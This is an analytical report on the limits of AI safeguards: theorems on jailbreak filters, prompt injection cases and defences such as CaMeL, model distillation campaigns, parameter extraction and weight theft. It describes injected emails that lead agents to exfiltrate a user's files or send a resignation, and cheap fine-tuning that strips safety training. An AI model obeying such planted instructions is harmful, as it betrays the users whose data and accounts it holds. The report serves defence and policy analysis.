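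The theorem does not apply if the filter is as powerful as the model. Having a second model of the same size read every exchange would roughly double the computation. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model rather than replace it with the filter. One answer is that a filter only has to give a verdict, so a developer can train it to be suspicious in ways that would make it a bad assistant. They also ask who makes sure that the filter itself is safe, which is harder to answer.

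The theorem applies only to filters outside the model, so it doesn't cover the probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, which reads the model's own activations. The probe may still miss some attacks.

Ball and colleagues proved that if a model and an attacker share a secret key, no efficient filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one more powerful than the model. This would matter if someone had sabotaged the model during training.

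Ball and colleagues proved a limit on filters that check a model's answers instead of its prompts. Any model has a counterpart whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem assumes that neither the filter nor the model can compute whether an output is harmful. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the proof needs this assumption because a computation that detected the harm would itself be a filter. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a plainly worded recipe for a weapon, which a competent reader can recognise.

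### Rewriting the prompt instead of blocking it

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt into a safe one before the model reads it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that no such defence can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged (preservation of usefulness) and make every rewritten prompt safe (completeness).

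The proof treats prompts as points in a connected space, with a danger score that varies smoothly from point to point. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ, and the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged. Some prompt with a score of exactly τ has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because the defence is continuous, it must leave that prompt unchanged too. The defence is therefore incomplete, since a complete one would turn every prompt into one that scores below τ.

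If the developer sets τ low enough that a prompt on the threshold is harmless, the theorem still holds but has no harmful consequence. Bhatt and colleagues give a stronger version in which some clearly unsafe prompts get through, but it assumes that the danger score rises steeply at the threshold compared with how much the defence can lower it.

The doubtful premise is continuity, because text consists of separate tokens, a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, and a refusal is an abrupt change rather than a gradual one. Bhatt and colleagues list what their theorem doesn't cover, including safety training, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and human review, which together make up most of the safeguards around Fable 5.

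The paper also gives a version for discrete prompts that does not assume continuity. It states that a complete defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must map at least two different prompts to the same one. Any system that replaces dangerous prompts with one standard safe prompt already does this, with little apparent harm.

A computer has checked the proofs, but as with the false step about 3^x, that doesn't show that the formal statement matches what people care about. The live experiments add less than they seem to, because in three of them the "defence" left every prompt unchanged, so the predicted failures were bound to match the actual ones.

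### Guarantees within limits

Some researchers have proved that a defence works, within limits. Certified robustness guarantees that if a system handles one input correctly, it will do the same for every sufficiently similar input. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) obtains this guarantee by deleting random parts of the prompt many times and combining the results.

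A simple version shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose a harmful prompt has 100 words, and the system draws many random samples of ten words each and refuses if most samples look harmful. In the original prompt, 95% of the samples look harmful. An attacker then replaces five words. About 58% of the samples contain none of the replaced words, so at most 42% can stop looking harmful. At least 53% still look harmful, so the system still refuses, whatever the new words are. If the attacker replaces six words, the guaranteed share falls to 47%, which is no longer a majority, so refusal is no longer guaranteed.

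On Llama-3, Cheng and colleagues report that their method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The certificate is separate from these measurements and covers only prompts within a certain number of changes from the original. Rewording the whole request takes it outside the certified region, even though a human reader would consider it the same request.

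*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) develops the same general approach, with a second stage meant to preserve more of the model's helpfulness. The defence can protect a closed model without access to its weights. The paper's theoretical analysis applies to smoothing defences in general, so developers can use it to compare them.

Amer and colleagues show that, for models that act as well as write, a monitor that sees every action before it happens and can stop it can enforce a ban on a list of actions without missing a banned action or blocking an allowed one. The monitor only needs to recognise the next action, not predict what a program will do. The ban has to be on the action itself, such as a payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. If the harm lies in the content of a message, the monitor has to judge that content and has the same limits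 as a filter.

### What the theorems rule out

The results bear on the five standards very unevenly.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rare behaviour (Wolf and colleagues) | Perfect resistance and a low cap on the success rate, for safety training alone, if a distinct bad component remains | Budgets and uplift, and all five standards once filters are added |
| Program behaviour (Glukhov and colleagues, Amer and colleagues, Pérez-Acle) | A filter with no errors of either kind, if outputs have no length limit | All five standards, if the filter may also block harmless programs |
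| Reversible codes (Glukhov and colleagues) | Perfect resistance from a filter that sees only the answers, unless it blocks everything | All five standards for filters that also see the requests |
| Harmless pieces (Glukhov and colleagues) | A guarantee of no uplift from judging each answer separately | The other four standards |
| Weak prompt filters (Ball and colleagues) | The first four standards, for a specially built model | All five standards for any particular real model |
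| Continuous rewriting (Bhatt and colleagues) | Perfect resistance from that kind of defence | The other four standards, and all five for defences that block |

Wolf and colleagues' theorem rules out a cap on the success rate because the right prompt makes the bad behaviour common. If the average score falls to −0.5 on a scale that ends at −1, at least half of the sentences must have negative scores. The specially built model fails so many standards because its attackers can disguise any harmful request in about the time it takes to write an innocent prompt.

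The argument about harmless pieces also qualifies the claim that perfect resistance implies all the other standards. Perfect resistance implies no uplift only if H, the set of prohibited outputs, includes every piece that could help someone do harm. H would then include a great deal of ordinary programming, and the model would be much less useful.

None of these theorems rules out perfect resistance in a system with layered safeguards like Fable 5's, but nobody has proved that such a system achieves it. The officials who wanted guardrails that nobody can circumvent were asking for something that nobody knows how to build or verify, which makes the demand impractical even if it is not mathematically impossible.

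The theorems have the least bearing on the standard of resisting attackers with limited resources. Settling whether a frontier model meets that standard would take a proof either that some attack is possible within the limit or that every attack exceeds it, and nobody has produced either. A developer who promises that a jailbreak will take a skilled attacker a month therefore has only test results to support the promise.

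## Prompt injection: attacks hidden in what the model reads

In prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering and compares it to phishing, in which an email tricks a person into giving something away.

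Several defences against jailbreaks don't work against prompt injection because they assume that the attacker is a customer. The attacker has no account for the company to ban, and identity checks verify the user, who is the victim. The no-uplift standard doesn't fit either, because the attacker wants the user's access to files, money or contacts, and even a weak model can forward a document.

### One stream of text

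For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their unread email, which includes a message from an attacker telling the assistant to send the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction, the attacker gets the documents without breaking into anything. The example comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about a web browser in which ChatGPT can click, type and use sites where the user is logged in.

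Forwarding a tax document is acceptable when the user asks for it, so a classifier that looks for harmful content may not flag the same request in an attacker's email. The assistant has to keep track of who wrote each sentence. This is hard for a language model because the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the attacker's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens and go through the same computation. Developers can put labels around the email and train the model to ignore any instructions between the labels. But the model has to interpret the labels as text too, and no separate mechanism stops it from acting on the email.

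### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Web developers used to have a problem that looks similar. Many websites built database commands, written in a language called SQL, by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, such as a surname in a search box. If the visitor typed SQL instead, the database could treat it as part of the command, and an attacker could read or change the whole database.

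The fix is called a parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database interprets the command before filling the blank with the visitor's text, so nothing in the text can change the command.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned security staff not to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, pointed out that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, mark which text is data, and train models to give the real instructions priority. In his view, all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction.

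David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", an older problem in which an attacker tricks a program into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after adding protections, it may not have a good use for a language model. He also tells readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

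In one place he writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks, but in another he writes that the risk can't be mitigated. The weaker claim is better supported. Today's models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but that doesn't prove that training could never produce one reliable enough for most purposes. A trained boundary would still be much harder to verify than the fix for SQL injection, which a programmer can check by reading a website's code to see whether it uses parameterised queries.

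SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

### OpenAI's view, and whether either body has changed its mind

OpenAI came to much the same conclusion two weeks after the NCSC. In its post on Atlas, it says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes it difficult to offer deterministic guarantees, which hold every time rather than with high probability. The Decoder was referring to this kind of warning in June when it cited OpenAI and doubted that the government could have an unhackable model.

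OpenAI tried to find attacks on Atlas's browser agent before criminals did. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model could try an idea in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the idea before committing to it. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over them.

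The search found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

Since then, OpenAI has put more emphasis on limiting the damage. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble ordinary manipulation of people. One that outside researchers reported to OpenAI looked like a routine office email about a restructuring, and it worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often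 without the necessary context.

The March post compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds the worker can give. OpenAI's equivalent is a check called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The system then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, although using one won't always be practical or affordable. But people fall for scams all the time, so resisting manipulation better than a person is still far from a guarantee.

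The NCSC's advice has moved in the same direction. On 20 August 2026 the centre published interim guidance on agents, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model, because attackers can get around them. This is consistent with what David C wrote in December, and neither body promises a cure in its 2026 advice.

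### Success rates, by number of attempts

A model can look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on how many attempts a test allows, as results for two Claude models show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 results, which come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that also worked with UK AISI. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results from that model's February 2026 system card.

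| Model and setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
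| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is weaker than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals at the time. The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure is 63%, which suggests that some situations resist repeated attacks while others fail quickly. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern when operating a screen. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to produce a success, yet about a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200 attempts. A company deploying an agent would therefore learn more from a list of the tasks where attacks succeeded than from the average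 success rate.

The difference between the two Opus 4.6 settings is larger than the effect of the safeguards. An agent that operates a screen can encounter text from almost anywhere, while a restricted coding environment probably leaves an attacker fewer openings. The 0% is a good result, but it doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail. If it came from 200 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

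Which of these figures matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who sends one email to each of 1,000 people with the same assistant could expect about 47 successes at a single-attempt success rate of 4.7%. Someone who wants one official's files can send a new email every day, so the rate after many attempts is more relevant. Such an attacker usually can't see why an attempt failed. David C suggests that organisations log failed tool calls, because these may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

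Newer models have improved on some tests. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. But on coding and computer use tests, it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so although it is more capable than Opus 4.8, it was not clearly safer in every setting.

### Taking away what an attack needs

Some designs give firmer guarantees by assuming that an attacker will fool the model and limiting what can happen next. The simplest removes a capability. Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Stealing data requires all three, because the attacker's instructions arrive in the untrusted content and the data leaves through the outside connection. If the agent lacks any one of them, the theft fails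 even if the attacker fools the model completely.

*The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has a similar list but widens the last item to include changing files and settings. The addition is useful because an attacker may want to delete or alter data rather than steal it.

An email assistant can't do its job without private data and untrusted content, so its developer can only remove the outside connection. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does roughly this for ChatGPT. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The mode came out for organisations in February and for personal accounts in June.

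Lockdown Mode makes an agent much less useful because it limits or turns off live web access, images in answers, file downloads, connections to other services, Deep Research and Agent Mode. OpenAI says most users don't need it. Workplace administrators can still allow particular apps, and each exception could again give an attacker a way to get data out.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop injected instructions from reaching the model. Willison quotes OpenAI's help page, which says an instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer. So an attacker who can't steal anything may still mislead the user.

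### Separating the planner from the text

Other designs let the agent keep all its capabilities but control how they connect. One pattern, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) credits to Willison, uses two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner sees only the user's request and decides what to do. The reader handles untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't act on instructions it finds there.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a draft contract to the address given in a supplier's email. The planner plans to find the email, have the reader extract the address, and send the draft there. If the email also tells the assistant to fetch other files, the assistant doesn't fetch them, because the plan has no such step. But an attacker who has tampered with the email can replace the address with their own, and the assistant then sends them the contract while doing exactly what the user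 asked.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to close this gap. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and is the only part of the system that can use tools. It stores the reader's answers as variables and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.

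Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, the values passed to it and their tags against a policy. In the example, the address is tagged as coming from an email, and the contract is tagged with the people allowed to read it. A policy can block the contract from being sent to any address that doesn't belong to one of those people.

The interpreter comes much closer than a safety classifier to what Anderson asked for in 1972. Every action has to go through it, and an attacker can't get past a rule about where a value came from by rewording an email. This guarantee covers the system's actions but doesn't make the language model harder to fool.

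The guarantee has gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. For example, a program that stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value reveals something about the secret by stopping. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that a computer can check plans before they run.

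CaMeL also doesn't block harmful requests from users, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy. It protects users from third parties, so a company would still need separate safeguards against jailbreaks.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends CaMeL for companies that can't retrain the model they use, because the design works without access to the model's internals. The paper also compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of a computer. If a sandboxed agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still get it to send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each message. The two methods can work together.

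| Design | What it guarantees, if it works as intended | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No outside communication | Injected text can't send data out | The agent can't send messages, use live websites or complete purchases |
| No private data, as when a browser agent is logged out | There is nothing private to steal | The agent can't use the user's accounts or files |
| No untrusted content | Outsiders can't reach the model with instructions | The agent can't read incoming email or the open web |
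| Separate planner and reader | Injected text can't add steps to the plan | The planner can't change course because of what the reader finds |
| CaMeL | As above, and data goes only where the policy allows | Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and strict ones block legitimate work |

The planner's inability to change course limits it even on ordinary tasks. If a user tells an assistant to read a client's email and do whatever the client asks, the right steps depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to see. Most people would expect a human assistant to handle this, but attackers exploit that kind of trust in an email's contents.

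### Agents on government data

Government agencies often need AI agents with all the risky capabilities at once. A tax office, for example, must read letters from anyone, keep private records on millions of people, and send replies.

The main guidance for agencies is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, including the NSA. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May, six weeks before the order against Fable 5. The guidance says that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection, and it concentrates on limiting the damage.

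The guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An agency that followed this literally would keep agents away from most personal records. But the guidance opens by saying that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure, where they support "mission-critical capabilities", so some organisations have evidently gone further than it advises.

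The guidance uses an invented example to show why access matters. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle purchasing. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker's actions appear to be a trusted agent's routine work.

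To prevent this, the guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and keeping agents from writing to the logs. It also suggests dividing work among an orchestrator, a reader and an actuator, which resembles CaMeL's separation of planning, reading and acting. It recommends filtering for prompt injection too, but says controls on inputs only partly mitigate the common risks. The NCSC's August advice adds that higher-risk agents should have only the network connections that someone has specifically allowed, and that organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately.

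The guidance relies heavily on human approval for consequential steps, but it notes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. An official who must approve hundreds of actions a day will probably stop reading them carefully. Approval is more useful when an agency reserves it for a few actions, such as payments and messages to outsiders, and blocks the rest automatically.

David C repeats a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in a discussion on X: a model reading text from someone should have only that person's privileges. An agent that reads a taxpayer's letter could then open that taxpayer's file but nobody else's, and draft a reply for an official to send. An instruction injected into the letter couldn't give the agent access to other people's records, and the agency would still save the time it takes to find the file and write a first draft.

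This arrangement doesn't protect the official from a misleading summary or recommendation. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. The attack doesn't need to steal data or use tools, because the attacker only wants a false score. Neither Lockdown Mode nor CaMeL would prevent it. An agency that uses a model to assess applications or benefit claims would need an official to read the original documents before deciding, which would lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

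## Model extraction: copying a model through its answers or stealing its weights

In model extraction, the attacker wants as much of the model as possible without paying to develop it, whereas an attacker who uses prompt injection usually wants the user's files or money. People use "stealing a model" for several acts. A rival can train its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Someone can work out part of the original's parameters by querying it through the public interface. A thief can also take the weight files.

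| | What the attacker ends up with | What limits the loss | Why some risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A different model with some of the original's abilities | Account checks, detection, hiding the model's reasoning | Customers pay for good answers, and good answers are good training material |
| Parameter recovery | So far, one layer of a few older models, and rough estimates of size | Showing customers less about how the model chose its words | Speed and knowledge also give hints about a model's size |
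| Weight theft | The model itself | Computer security and staff vetting | The machines that serve customers have to load the weights |

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model, the student, to make those answers more probable. Companies routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. The student does not receive the original's weights and can be quite different in size and design.

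The most useful training material is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies overrated such defences because they tested the student straight after distillation. A serious competitor would then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the student for correct answers. In the paper's mathematics tests, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

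Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the student sometimes produces. A student that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.95^100), which gives the training a correct answer to strengthen. Distillation increased the number of problems the student could solve occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably.

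This extra training undid a defence called antidistillation sampling, which alters a model's answers so that they make poor training material. Settings that cut the original model's accuracy by 10% or 30% held the student back at first, but after reinforcement learning the student did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. Only a setting that cut the original's accuracy by 86% did lasting damage to the student, and that would make the original too inaccurate to sell.

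Hiding the reasoning didn't help much either. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on the summaries and answers that customers can get from commercial models improved about as much as it would have with the full reasoning. However, Javaheri and colleagues used this combination only on students of up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and tested them on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The effect could be smaller for work that is harder to check.

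A company could withhold more, but that would make its model less useful to customers. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all the steps, and so does a competitor who is collecting proofs to train on. The company can't keep copiers from learning anything unless it stops selling answers. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) treats this as a trade-off between keeping a model useful to honest customers and making it less useful to someone copying it.

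### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger numbers and adds more companies.

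| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
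| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total. The two totals cover different periods, and Anthropic may have got better at spotting distillation, so the increase doesn't show how fast distillation grew. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

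Distillation is hard to detect because individual requests usually look harmless. The February figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't make any one account stand out. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill.

Even that clue is missing when real customers write the requests, because the requests look like ordinary use. Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

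Banning accounts slows a campaign but may not end it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. MiniMax also adapted during its campaign, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The classifiers that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers also seem to have hindered distillation somewhat. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff thought weaker. A company's protection from distillation therefore depends partly on its rivals having good classifiers too. Anthropic also found in its research that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or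 hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with both and which the student can still learn when dangerous topics are blocked.

### Whether distillation is theft

US officials used stronger language than Anthropic had. On 22 July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model a week earlier. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

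*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who wrote sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. He left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first on sale. A company can also train on another model's answers in a late stage that is much shorter than the rest of training. Still, the dates make it very unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable 5.

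In a joint September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also repeated the claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's own September account gives little support for this claim, because it describes campaigns against the company's Opus models and doesn't mention Fable 5 in its section on Moonshot. The agencies may have evidence they didn't publish.

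The agencies' dates for DeepSeek can't all be right. They say it distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may have combined two periods, but the mistake gives some reason to doubt the rest of the list.

The agencies also conclude from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, but scale alone doesn't show that. In February, Anthropic made the milder claim that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues fit Anthropic's claim better, because their distilled student models did best after a lot of further training.

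DeepSeek's researchers rebutted an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, and China's commerce ministry responded to the latest one. *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms.

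Both governments agree that distillation can be legitimate, and the US agencies say so at the start of their advisory. Shen quotes several AI experts who argued that distillation can't be theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Anthropic also still has its model after others distill it, though it has lost some of its lead.

The complaint about how the laboratories got access seems stronger to me than the complaint about copying.

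According to Anthropic, the resellers they relied on opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and used access keys stolen from real customers. That is fraud, whether or not distillation itself is acceptable. A company that paid under its own name and trained a rival model on the answers would have broken Anthropic's terms of service, which is a contract dispute rather than theft.

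The agencies advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Results on antidistillation sampling suggest that a determined competitor could still train a model successfully despite mild alterations. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic had already apologised in June for a hidden safeguard on Fable 5.

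### Recovering parameters through the public interface

Distillation copies what a model does, but queries can also reveal some of its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that queries can't determine. This cost less than $20. The researchers also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, meaning how many values the model passes from one layer to the next, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that the widths were right.

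The final layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version the share is about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than this layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. Their attack was still the first to extract precise information from a deployed model of this kind, and they wanted to show that such attacks can work on the largest commercial models.

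OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The simplest defence was to remove a setting that lets customers make chosen words more or less likely. Some customers had good uses for it, such as keeping a model's output within set constraints, so removing it also made the models less useful, though this was a much smaller loss than withholding the steps of a proof.

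Two years later, in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what they could still learn about a model through an interface with such restrictions. They used 32 open models, whose true dimensions are public. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and those of parameter count by about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters could easily be estimated at 50 billion or 150 billion. For models with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million.

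The restrictions therefore seem to have worked fairly well, since an attacker now pays far more for a much less precise estimate. The remaining clues would be harder to remove. Part of the estimate comes from how quickly the model responds, which a provider could disguise only by making customers wait. Ellis and colleagues also describe a method by Li (2026) that estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, which a provider can't hide without reducing the model's factual knowledge.

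### Taking the weight files

Someone who copies the weight files has the complete model and can run it on any hardware powerful enough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers a laboratory could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the laboratory can probably stop |
|---|---|
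| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

These levels rate security by the resources an attacker would need to defeat it, as the ratings for safes do, and even SL5 would only "probably" stop the attackers it is designed for. Nevo and colleagues thought that no laboratory could reach SL5 at the time, and that a laboratory would need help from national security agencies to do so.

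Laboratories say little about which level they have reached, partly because the details would help a thief. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. That corresponds to SL3 at most, though Anthropic may well have gone further by 2026. If it hasn't, its security is inadequate against Chinese and Russian military intelligence, the threat in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 2026.

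A laboratory that sells a model's answers can't keep the weights on a disconnected machine. It has to load them onto many machines, let staff maintain those machines, and send data out all day. One defence is to cap how much data can leave. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or one terabyte in all, and the service sends out 100 million answers a day of 5 kilobytes each, or half a terabyte. A thief would have to move as much data as the service normally sends in two days. A cap close to normal traffic makes the theft slow and easier to notice, but not impossible.

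### Why safeguards don't protect a stolen model

A thief who runs Fable 5's weights elsewhere can leave out its classifiers, access controls and monitoring. The safety training is stored in the weights, but whoever holds them can retrain the model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained one of Meta's models with a single graphics processor and less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

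So even if Anthropic had given officials guardrails that no customer could get around, those guardrails would not have restrained someone who stole the model's weights. A distilled model doesn't inherit them either. Its developer can add safeguards, but distillation doesn't require it to.

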